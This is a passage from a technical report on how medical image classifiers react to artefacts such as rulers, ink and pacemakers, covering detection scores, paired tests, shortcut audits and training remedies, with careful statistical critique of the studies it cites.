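| Mahalanobis, sum of all layers except the last hidden one | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

At the last hidden layer, the Mahalanobis score was slightly worse than softmax confidence, so using hidden features isn't enough by itself. The figures for the best layer are optimistic because the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to find it. The sum is a fairer guide to what a hospital could achieve without knowing the artefact in advance. Pacemakers were easiest to detect in a deep part of the network, so an early layer would have been a poor choice for them.

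Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors at once. They divide the network into four stretches, which they call branches, and give each its own score:

branch score = Σₗ (Dₗ − mₗ) / sₗ

Here Dₗ is the image's Mahalanobis distance at layer l, and mₗ and sₗ are the mean and standard deviation of that distance over the training images. Dividing by sₗ keeps one layer from dominating the sum. The system flags an image if any of the four scores exceeds its threshold.

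This approach reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of familiar images accepted and the share of unfamiliar ones flagged) of 71.4% on pacemakers and women's X-rays together, compared with 68.1% for a tuned weighting of the layers. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the same two kinds of unfamiliar image, and describe the result as an upper bound. Adding detectors also increases false alarms.

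### Ink the colour of a lesion

Pacemakers and grey squares differ in many ways, so those tests don't show which property of an artefact makes it hard to detect. Anthony and colleagues examined colour in a 2026 study, which is the largest comparison in this report of how detectors handle artefacts. They tested 40 detection methods with 3,795 settings, using three network designs and seven benchmarks made from skin photographs, chest X-rays, and pictures of pills and metal nuts. They also labelled the artefacts in 11,355 images by colour.

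For the skin tests, they trained networks to separate malignant from benign lesions on 25,266 photographs without rulers, ink or colour charts, then tested them on photographs with ink or charts. They classed an artefact as similar in colour to the lesions if the straight-line distance between its average red, green and blue values and those of the lesions was below 90. The average lesion is a reddish brown (176, 116, 77). Red charts are 81 units away, yellow 86, white 100 and black 124. Yellow therefore counts as similar and white as dissimilar, although their distances differ by only 14 units.

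Most detectors were better at detecting artefacts that looked more like the familiar part of the image, the opposite of what one would expect. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 77.0% on red ink but 63.6% on green, purple and black ink. Anthony and colleagues named this the Invisible Gorilla Effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting the passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

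On average, the AUROC was 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colours with feature-based methods and 1.5 points lower with confidence-based ones. These averages give ink and colour charts equal weight. Separating them, using the published results for each method, gives a different picture:

| Test | Images with similar colours | Images with dissimilar colours | Mean drop, 17 feature-based methods | Mean drop, 13 confidence-based methods |
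|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 22 | 2,342 | 12.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Colour charts | 947 | 1,186 | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |

The whole difference between the two families comes from the ink, and the published supplement lists only 22 photographs with nothing but red ink. With so few photographs, an AUROC of 77% has a standard error of about 6 points. The paper's narrow confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, because they describe the variation between 25 trained networks, all tested on the same 22 photographs. Likewise, the paper's significance test for red against green ink (p = 3.28 × 10⁻⁶) shows that retraining the network would give a similar result, but not that different red-ink photographs would.

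The supplement also reports the area under the risk-coverage curve. This measure depends on the number of images of each colour, although the supplement presents it as unaffected. Random scores would give about 0.35% for the red ink and 27% for the other colours, because many more photographs contain the other colours. The Mahalanobis score's values of 0.10% for red and 17.5% for the other colours are therefore not comparable.

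### Changing the colour and nothing else

Photographs with red charts might differ from those with black ones in other ways, such as the clinic they came from. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. When they turned red, orange and yellow charts black, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. When they gave the other charts the colour of a lesion, it rose from 95.4% to 96.1%. The patients and lesions were the same in each comparison, so they can't explain the changes.

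Some methods reacted to the editing itself. The Residual score, which measures the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data, fell from 93.1% to 67.2% on the charts turned black and from 92.6% to 69.9% on the charts given the colour of a lesion. Comparing the two recoloured sets with each other reduces this problem, since both contain edits. The mean difference between them was 3.7 points for feature-based methods and 4.2 for confidence-based ones. Colour therefore still has a visible effect, but there is no sign that it hurts feature-based methods more than confidence-based ones.

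The chest X-rays provide the best evidence that the familiar object matters, not just the artefact's colour. The researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which looks bright on an X-ray, and added small squares of varying brightness to 1,282 test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, and its AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% from the brightest squares to the darkest. The researchers then darkened the heart in the images and trained new networks. With these networks, the score detected dark squares better, and its AUROC fell by 4.3% from the darkest squares to the brightest. Darkening the hearts would not have reversed the order if bright squares were simply easier to detect.

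The industrial tests add little evidence. They included only eight metal nuts with blue ink and eight with black, and the two inks are almost equally far from the colour of the nuts, at 41 and 45 units. The supplement also labels blue as the similar colour in one place and black in another.

Missing an artefact matters more if it also causes errors. According to the conference slides, the ResNet18's accuracy was 90.8% on familiar images and 74.3% on OOD ones. It fell by 20 points with purple ink and 9 with black, both in the group on which most detectors performed worse. The correlation between the loss of accuracy and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was only 0.39. This figure is rough because there were so few ink colours, but it gives no reason to treat distance as a measure of how much an artefact reduces accuracy.

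### Directions in which familiar images already vary

The Mahalanobis score gives little weight to shifts in directions where the training images already vary a lot. Skin and lesions vary a lot in colour, and Anthony and colleagues suggest that dissimilar colours shift images mainly in these directions, so the score changes little.

To test this, they applied principal component analysis to the features of the training images. They then measured how well each resulting direction, on its own, separated artefacts with similar colours from artefacts with dissimilar ones. Directions with more variance tended to separate the two groups better, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

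They then removed the five directions most sensitive to colour. If the columns of U are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new features are

z⊥ = (I − UUᵀ) z

where I is the identity matrix. UUᵀz is the part of the features that lies along the five directions, so subtracting it leaves the rest. The researchers chose the directions using colour charts and applied them to ink:

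| Feature-based score | Red ink, before | Other ink, before | Red ink, after | Other ink, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 75.8% |
| FeatureNorm | 75.1% | 52.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| XOOD-M | 80.8% | 63.9% | 68.5% | 61.0% |

The projection almost closed the gap for the first two scores by improving detection of the other colours. XOOD-M got worse on both red ink and the other colours. Directions found with charts helped with ink, which suggests that a hospital wouldn't need examples of every artefact. But it would still need some artefacts sorted by colour, and the number of directions removed matters a great deal. Removing ten instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis score to 53.7% on red ink and 59.4% on the other colours.

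The explanation doesn't fully account for why the projection works. Projection gives the colour directions no weight, so if too little weight were the only problem, it should make detection worse. It can help if those directions add more to the distances of ordinary images than to those of inked ones. Suppose a colour direction adds 1 to the squared distance of an ordinary image and 0.2 to that of an inked one, while a second direction adds 1 and 1.6. The inked image then looks more familiar, because its total is 1.8 and the ordinary image's is 2. Without the colour direction, the inked image looks less familiar, at 1.6 against 1. The paper doesn't report these contributions separately, so it is unclear whether this happened.

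Anthony and colleagues also tried colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and could teach a network to ignore colour. The results were mixed. Light jitter clearly raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC, to 85.6% on red ink and 70.9% on the other colours, but slightly widened the gap between them. For softmax confidence, red ink became harder to detect (69.8% to 63.5%) and the other colours easier (68.7% to 71.8%), which reversed the effect. Heavy jitter also lowered accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 points.

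One detector showed no drop on any of the three skin tests, which used ink, charts and recoloured charts. It reconstructs each picture with a separate diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and flags the pictures it reconstructs badly. It takes almost 5 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the Mahalanobis score.

### Is confidence blind to artefacts?

The study also limits what one can conclude about softmax confidence. These are AUROCs from the main and supplementary results for the three network designs, of which VGG16 is an older convolutional network and ViT-B/32 a vision transformer:

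| Network | Artefact | Softmax, similar colours | Softmax, dissimilar colours | Mahalanobis, similar colours | Mahalanobis, dissimilar colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ink | 69.8% | 68.7% | 77.0% | 63.6% |
| ResNet18 | charts | 57.5% | 55.4% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| VGG16 | ink | 60.1% | 59.8% | 80.0% | 52.4% |
| VGG16 | charts | 45.5% | 45.0% | 74.4% | 74.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | ink | 69.2% | 69.1% | 79.5% | 69.4% |
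| ViT-B/32 | charts | 58.7% | 58.6% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

On green, purple and black ink, nine of the 13 confidence-based methods had an AUROC above 70% with the ResNet18, compared with four of the 17 feature-based methods. Plain softmax confidence, at 68.7%, beat 13 of the feature-based methods, even though the comparison favoured them. The researchers reported each method at its best setting for each artefact, which for the Mahalanobis score meant the best of 66 layers, while softmax confidence had no setting to choose.

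So a classifier's confidence can help detect some artefacts. The classifier tended to be less confident about photographs with ink than about those without it, perhaps because ink covers part of the lesion or because doctors mark lesions that are harder to classify. The ink may still have raised its confidence for some photographs.

With charts, the order reversed. If a clinic set the threshold so that the ResNet18's detector accepted 80% of familiar photographs, softmax confidence would accept 75% of photographs with dissimilar charts, and the Mahalanobis score only 1.4%. For dissimilar ink, softmax confidence would accept 52% and the Mahalanobis score 64%. Neither score detects ink well enough, and a clinic that had tested the Mahalanobis score only on charts would have had no warning of this.

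### Combining the scores

Anthony and Kamnitsas's filter for ruler photographs applied a separate threshold to each score. One can also merge two scores into one number, but doing this carelessly loses the ability of confidence to separate correct predictions from mistakes. To explain why, *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) divides images into three groups: familiar images that the classifier gets right, familiar images that it gets wrong, and OOD images. A useful filter accepts only the first group, whereas an OOD detector should accept both familiar groups.

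A score can therefore get better at OOD detection while becoming less useful as a filter. Xia and Bouganis show this with a ResNet50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and tested on plant photographs from another collection. The energy score beat softmax confidence at OOD detection, but only because it scored misclassified familiar images more like correctly classified ones. It was no better at separating OOD images from correct predictions.

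Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), starts from softmax confidence S₁ and a second score S₂ that is usually lower for OOD images. The combined score is

C = −(1 − S₁)(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

They set a to three standard deviations below the average of S₂ on familiar images, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. If an image's second score is d standard deviations below the average, this simplifies to

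C = −(1 − S₁)(1 + exp(d − 3))

The first factor is how far the confidence falls short of 1, and the second multiplies that shortfall when the features look unusual. Suppose a clinic accepts images with C of at least −0.1, which for confidence alone would mean a threshold of 0.90:

| Standard deviations below average | Shortfall multiplied by | Lowest confidence accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.905 |
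| 2 | 1.37 | 0.927 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 0.988 |
| 8 | 149 | 0.9993 |

SIRC rejects only a few familiar images that confidence alone would have accepted. If the second score follows a bell curve, about 98% of familiar images score above the point two standard deviations below the average. Among these, the only additional rejections are images with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.927. A Mahalanobis threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images would reject that 5% however confident the predictions were.

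Simpler ways of combining the two scores involve larger trade-offs. If the scores are added, a given rise in one always offsets the same fall in the other, so better detection of OOD images comes with worse separation of right and wrong predictions. Multiplying them has the further problem that adding a constant to S₂ changes the ranking, even though the constant carries no information.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC with several convolutional networks on OOD images ranging from ImageNet classes similar to the known ones to textures, tissue slides and random noise. SIRC matched or beat softmax confidence at accepting only correct predictions on familiar images, which existing OOD detectors did not do consistently. The size of any benefit depends on how many inputs are OOD, which a clinic may not know, and on how much worse it is to accept an OOD input than an ordinary mistake.

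Their OOD images all showed objects outside the known classes, so the results don't cover cases like a ruler beside a known lesion. The formula suggests that SIRC is weaker in such cases, because an artefact that raises confidence also shrinks the shortfall that the second factor multiplies. In the example, SIRC rejects an image with a confidence of 0.95 if its second score is just over 3 standard deviations below the average. At a confidence of 0.9999, the score has to be almost 10 standard deviations below. Separate thresholds for the two scores would reject the image at the same distance in both cases, but would also reject more correct predictions.

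The choice of second score matters too. Xia and Bouganis used two, one of which is the sum of the absolute activations in the last hidden layer. This sum tends to be lower for unknown objects, but an artefact that activates extra features raises it. In the toy network, ruler marks that resemble an irregular edge raise the sum from 3 to 4, so both parts of the combined score would make the photograph look more familiar.

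The other second score is Residual. ViM, another combined method, adds it to a score from the output layer. Anthony and colleagues tested both ViM and Residual. On dissimilar ink, ViM had an AUROC of 74.5%, compared with 58.3% for Residual and 68.7% for softmax confidence. On dissimilar charts, ViM reached only 64.0%, while Residual reached 92.6%. Much of that difference is probably because Residual's result came from the best of 66 layers, while ViM had no choice of layer. An early-layer Mahalanobis score could serve as the second score in SIRC, provided that it is lower for images with artefacts and doesn't already separate right from wrong predictions. One could test this combination on the existing photographs with ink and charts by choosing the layer on one artefact and measuring the result on the other.

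## How can one test a classifier for the effect and reduce it?

Even a detector that flags every photograph with a ruler does not show how the ruler affects the diagnosis. To measure that, one has to run the classifier on the same photograph with and without the ruler, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did with their 478 pairs. A clinic can run a similar test on its own software without knowing how the manufacturer trained it.

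### A paired test

1. Collect photographs that already contain the artefact, without first checking what the classifier predicts for them. Picking photographs that it got wrong would exaggerate the effect.
2. Make a copy of each photograph with the artefact painted out.
3. Make a second copy as a control. Leave the artefact in place and paint over an equally large patch of ordinary skin elsewhere.
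4. Run the classifier on all three versions and record the logit margin (here, the melanoma logit minus the nevus logit), the confidence and the predicted class. If the software shows only a probability of melanoma, p, the margin is log(p/(1 − p)).

The control shows how much the painting itself changes the output. If painting affects both copies equally, the control's margin minus the margin of the copy without the artefact equals the effect of the artefact alone. The subtraction is least reliable where a ruler overlaps the lesion.

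The following table shows ten invented pairs. We assume the control edits never changed the margin by more than 0.2, so painting can't explain the differences.

| Lesion | Margin without ruler | Margin with ruler | Prediction without ruler | Prediction with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, nevus | −4.0 | −1.0 | nevus, 0.98 | nevus, 0.73 |
| 2, nevus | −3.5 | −0.5 | nevus, 0.97 | nevus, 0.62 |
| 3, nevus | −3.5 | −1.5 | nevus, 0.97 | nevus, 0.82 |
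| 4, nevus | −3.0 | −0.5 | nevus, 0.95 | nevus, 0.62 |
| 5, nevus | −2.0 | 1.0 | nevus, 0.88 | melanoma, 0.73 |
| 6, nevus | −1.0 | 2.5 | nevus, 0.73 | melanoma, 0.92 |
| 7, nevus | −0.5 | 3.0 | nevus, 0.62 | melanoma, 0.95 |
| 8, melanoma | −0.5 | 2.0 | nevus, 0.62 | melanoma, 0.88 |
| 9, melanoma | 0.5 | 3.5 | melanoma, 0.62 | melanoma, 0.97 |
| 10, melanoma | 2.0 | 4.5 | melanoma, 0.88 | melanoma, 0.99 |

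Comparing average confidence would miss the harm the ruler does, because the average is 0.82 both with and without it. If a clinic accepted only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, it would accept four in either case. All four are right without the rulers, but two are wrong with them, because the classifier now confidently diagnoses lesions 6 and 7 as melanomas.

The average change in confidence hides this because the gains and losses nearly cancel. The ruler pushes every lesion's margin towards melanoma by about 3 points, which raises confidence only if the margin started above about −1.5. Lesions 1 to 5 started below that value and lost confidence, while lesions 6 to 10 gained about as much. The changes in margin don't cancel, because the margin rose in all ten pairs, by 2.85 on average. If rises and falls were equally likely, all ten would rise in about one test in 1,000.

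A clinic can measure the changes in margin and confidence before it knows the true diagnoses. It needs the diagnoses only to count how many predictions became confidently wrong, and ten pairs are too few for that count. If the ruler caused such an error in one photograph out of 20, a clinic that tested ten pairs would have a 60% chance of seeing no errors of this kind. With about 60 pairs, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

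### Looking for artefacts nobody has listed

The paired test requires someone to suspect an artefact and paint it out. OSCAR, the method that Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, can narrow the search to parts of the image. It compares the region rankings of the tested network (T), the sex classifier (S) and the network trained on balanced data (B). If r is the correlation between two rankings, the partial correlation is

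(r_TS − r_TB r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

This measures how much the tested network and the sex classifier agree beyond what the balanced network explains. If the other two correlations are 0.5, an r_TS of 0.8 gives 0.73 and an r_TS of 0.25 gives zero.

Achara and colleagues trained networks on about 10,000 chest X-rays in which fluid around the lungs almost always occurred in patients of one sex. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it fell towards zero as they added exceptions to the training data. On photographs of faces, where hair colour was correlated with gender, the method highlighted the lower part of the face. On X-rays, the evidence was spread across the image, perhaps because of shadows from breast tissue.

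OSCAR doesn't need anyone to mark the shortcut in the images, but it does need labels for an attribute that might be correlated with the shortcut. Using labels for the hospital instead of the patient's sex, for example, might reveal text burned into one corner. The images must also be roughly aligned, because the method combines rankings over many photographs and could miss a ruler that lies on a different side of each lesion.

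The same study shows that finding an artefact in a network's hidden features isn't enough to tell how much the network uses it. A simple classifier could recognise the patient's sex from the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 with an AUROC of 92% when the training data were strongly biased and 91% when they were balanced. But the biased network did much worse on patients who didn't fit the correlation.

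Other audits start from the features that a model has learned. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model that accepts both images and text had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts it used most was "wiring", and the X-rays that activated this concept most strongly showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. This makes wires a good candidate for a paired test, but the ranking alone doesn't show how much a wire would change a diagnosis.

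In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's activations as a combination of features, only a few of them active at a time. They automated the search for spurious features in a chest X-ray model and trained the model to stop relying on them. The penalty added during training is the average of ν², where ν measures how strongly the output responds to a suspect feature. The feature can stay in the hidden layers as long as it doesn't affect the output. They report that accuracy in the worst group reached its ceiling in a test with a built-in spurious correlation.

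Confidence at a network's intermediate layers can also warn of a shortcut. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) attached a small classifier to each of several layers of a ResNet18. When they added a shortcut to the training X-rays, these classifiers became more confident than those in a network trained on clean images. Noise spread over the whole image raised confidence in the earliest layers, while small squares raised it in later ones. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) applies the approach to real shortcuts in a pretrained medical model and also studies the model's calibration. Unusually high confidence in early layers suggests that a network has learned an easy shortcut, but a person still has to identify it.

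### Balancing the training data

If rulers go with melanoma in the training photographs, the simplest remedy is to break that correlation before training. One can collect more of the rare combinations, show them to the network more often, or give them more weight in the loss. The weight that makes rulers and diagnoses independent is

weight = P(diagnosis) / P(diagnosis | ruler or no ruler)

Suppose an archive has photographs of 500 melanomas, 400 with rulers, and 500 nevi, 100 with rulers. A melanoma with a ruler gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a nevus with a ruler gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For photographs without rulers, the two weights are swapped. Each of the four groups then counts as 250 photographs, so a ruler no longer helps to predict the diagnosis.

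Müller and Berens tested the version of balancing that repeats rare combinations. In their chest X-rays, the presence or absence of fluid around the lungs matched the patient's sex in 95% of the training images. When they reversed this correlation in the test images, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 46% for detecting fluid, and balancing raised it to 84%. This is strong evidence that balancing improves the diagnosis. However, balancing required knowing the patients' sex beforehand, and the study measured the ranking of diagnoses, not the confidence on images with an unfamiliar artefact.

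Balancing needs examples of every combination. If only five of the 500 nevi had rulers, each would need a weight of about 40, and a network could memorise them. If none had rulers, weighting couldn't help. Fel and colleagues' penalty is more promising in such cases, because it reached ceiling accuracy in the worst group even on bird pictures whose backgrounds always matched the bird. Balancing is also harder when the spurious feature is a whole background, with many possible values. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) notes that drawing equal numbers of images from each group doesn't work well in that case.

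### Does this training also improve detection?

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) tested whether removing a correlation helps to detect spurious OOD inputs, which share a feature with the training data, such as a water background. When a classifier is trained with the weights above, the background no longer helps it predict the label, so it should no longer confidently classify a boat on water as a "waterbird".

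Feature-based detectors need a further step, because a network can ignore the background in its output but still encode it. For these detectors, Zhang and Ranganath minimise

weighted classification loss + λ I(z; r, y)

where z is the spurious feature, r the activations in the last hidden layer and y the label. I is the mutual information, which is zero only if z tells one nothing about r and y together. Including y matters. Suppose a hidden feature is 1 for melanomas with a ruler and −1 for melanomas without one, while the values for nevi are the other way round. Over all the balanced data, the feature is unrelated to rulers, but it reveals the ruler as soon as one knows the diagnosis.

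The penalty also has to use the weighted data. If rulers nearly always appeared with melanoma and the penalty used the original data, the network could satisfy the penalty only by discarding most of what it had learned about melanoma.

Zhang and Ranganath report that both kinds of detector improved substantially and still worked about as well as before on unknown objects without the shared feature. Ming and colleagues had found little benefit from training for invariance across environments, so the choice of training method seems to matter. Results on the bird pictures depended on the random seed used to combine birds and backgrounds, which is a reason for caution.

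This method has the most direct evidence on confidence of the training remedies here, because one of the detectors was softmax confidence. But it was designed for unknown objects with a familiar background, and a nevus beside a ruler is a known object. It also requires at least rough knowledge of the spurious feature. If that feature isn't labelled, Zhang and Ranganath suggest training a second network to predict the image's class label from its outer border, and using that network's probabilities to calculate the weights. For skin photographs, this might cover frames and many rulers without anyone labelling them. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) makes the more general point that robustness to spurious correlations requires some knowledge beyond the images and their labels.

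If training removes all information about rulers from the hidden features, a detector that uses those features can no longer find rulers. This does no harm if the diagnosis no longer depends on rulers, but a hospital that wants to reject every photograph with a ruler would need a separate detector.

### Separating the features inside the network

Müller and Berens also tested methods that split the last hidden layer in two. One part predicts the disease, the other predicts the confounder (a property correlated with the disease), and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the two parts. A related method, adversarial training, uses a single set of features and changes them until a second classifier can no longer predict the confounder from them.

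The table gives the AUROC for the disease on test images that reversed the training correlation. In the retinal scans, the confounder was a filter that the researchers had applied.

| Training method | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% | 74% |
| Balancing | 84% | 90% |
| Adversarial training | 64% | 93% |
| Separation by distance correlation | 49% | 88% |
| Separation by distance correlation, with balancing | 85% | 98% |
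| Separation by mutual information | 85% | 97% |

On the X-rays, adding separation to balancing gave no clear improvement, since the results varied by 3 to 5 points between training runs. It seemed to help more on the retinal scans, but the result for balancing alone varied by 9 points. Müller and Berens recommend combining balancing with distance correlation, which measures both linear and nonlinear dependence. Mutual information worked about as well but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, versus 3 minutes for the combination.

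Separation did remove more information about the confounder. A simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the part of the network meant for the disease with 67% accuracy after balancing and 54% after the combined method. The two methods had almost the same AUROC for the disease. A network can encode a property without using it, so removing more of this information has no obvious benefit for the X-ray diagnosis. It could matter for a feature-based detector, but the benchmark didn't test detection or confidence. Every method also needed labels for the confounder.

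### Learning from a small, clean dataset

Boland and colleagues use two networks instead. They train a "teacher" on a small set of images without the shortcut, then train a "student" on the rest of the data, where the shortcut is common. The student has to fit the labels and also match the teacher's probabilities at the output and at intermediate layers.

Researchers tested this by adding noise or small squares to skin photographs and chest X-rays. The next table shows results for a square in a fixed position. In the training images, the square appeared in every image with the disease and in none without it. In the test images, it was equally common with and without the disease. The sensitivity gap is the difference in the share of diseased patients detected between images with the square and images without it.

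| Training method | Skin, sensitivity gap | Skin, AUROC | X-rays, sensitivity gap | X-rays, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 points | 60.0% | 100 points | 53.3% |
| Teacher, output only | 62 points | 66.7% | 66 points | 64.0% |
| Teacher, intermediate layers too | 4 points | 77.7% | 8 points | 74.7% |
| No teacher, penalty on early confidence | 7 points | 73.1% | 11 points | 67.7% |
| Ordinary, on data without squares | 6 points | 80.9% | 2 points | 75.5% |

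The teacher brought the network close to one trained on clean data, but only when it also guided the intermediate layers. It helped less with noise on X-rays, where a gap of 38 points remained. For the skin photographs, even a teacher trained on 56 images reduced the gap substantially.

The method in the fourth row may be the most interesting for unfamiliar artefacts. It has no teacher and only penalises the network for confident predictions at intermediate layers. This closed most of the gap without clean images or any knowledge of the square, though AUROC was 5 to 7 points lower than with the teacher. Discouraging early confidence could therefore reduce reliance on easy features that nobody has identified.

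Although the method uses confidence, the published comparisons measure AUROC and sensitivity, so they don't show whether a new artefact would still raise the student's confidence. Someone also has to recognise the shortcut well enough to keep it out of the teacher's clean set. The student was noticeably worse when a fixed square appeared in only 5% of the teacher's diseased images. "Clean" meant free of the added noise or squares, so the tests don't show whether a teacher can remove the influence of rulers in the original skin photographs.

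### Why a remedy for rulers may not work for scale bars

Balancing removes the benefit of using a particular artefact, but it doesn't remove every feature that the artefact activates. Suppose hairs went with melanoma in training, so that thin lines count towards it. The training photographs also contained rulers with printed numbers, equally often with each diagnosis. A network could learn this melanoma margin:

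2 × edge irregularity + 3 × thin lines − 3 × printed numbers

A ruler that adds 1 to both the thin-line and printed-number features changes the margin by 3 − 3 = 0, so the network passes a paired test with rulers. A scale bar without numbers adds 3 to the margin. For an unclear lesion with an edge irregularity of 0.2, the ruler leaves the confidence at 0.60, but the scale bar raises it to 0.97.

Training on balanced ruler photographs can bring a ruler's effect on the margin close to zero, but it is not guaranteed to reduce the effect of an artefact that changes the activations in a different direction.

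Removing one correlation can also make a network rely more on another. If a cancer centre's photographs have both rulers and black frames, a network that can no longer use rulers may rely more on frames. Müller and Berens point to this risk, citing work on COVID-19 X-rays in which networks had several redundant shortcuts available. Boland and colleagues' method still worked when they added two shortcuts at once, but both were in the student's training data. The result is encouraging for archives with several known and unknown correlations, but it is weaker evidence about an artefact that first appears after training.

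The most informative test of a remedy would use artefacts that the developer did not use to create it. For example, a developer could balance the training data for rulers, then run paired tests with ink, frames and scale bars. The tests also need several designs of each kind of artefact. In Winkler and colleagues' study of commercial software, two of the six scale bars caused no significant rise in false alarms, so a tester who had picked one at random would have had a one-in-three chance of concluding that scale bars were safe.
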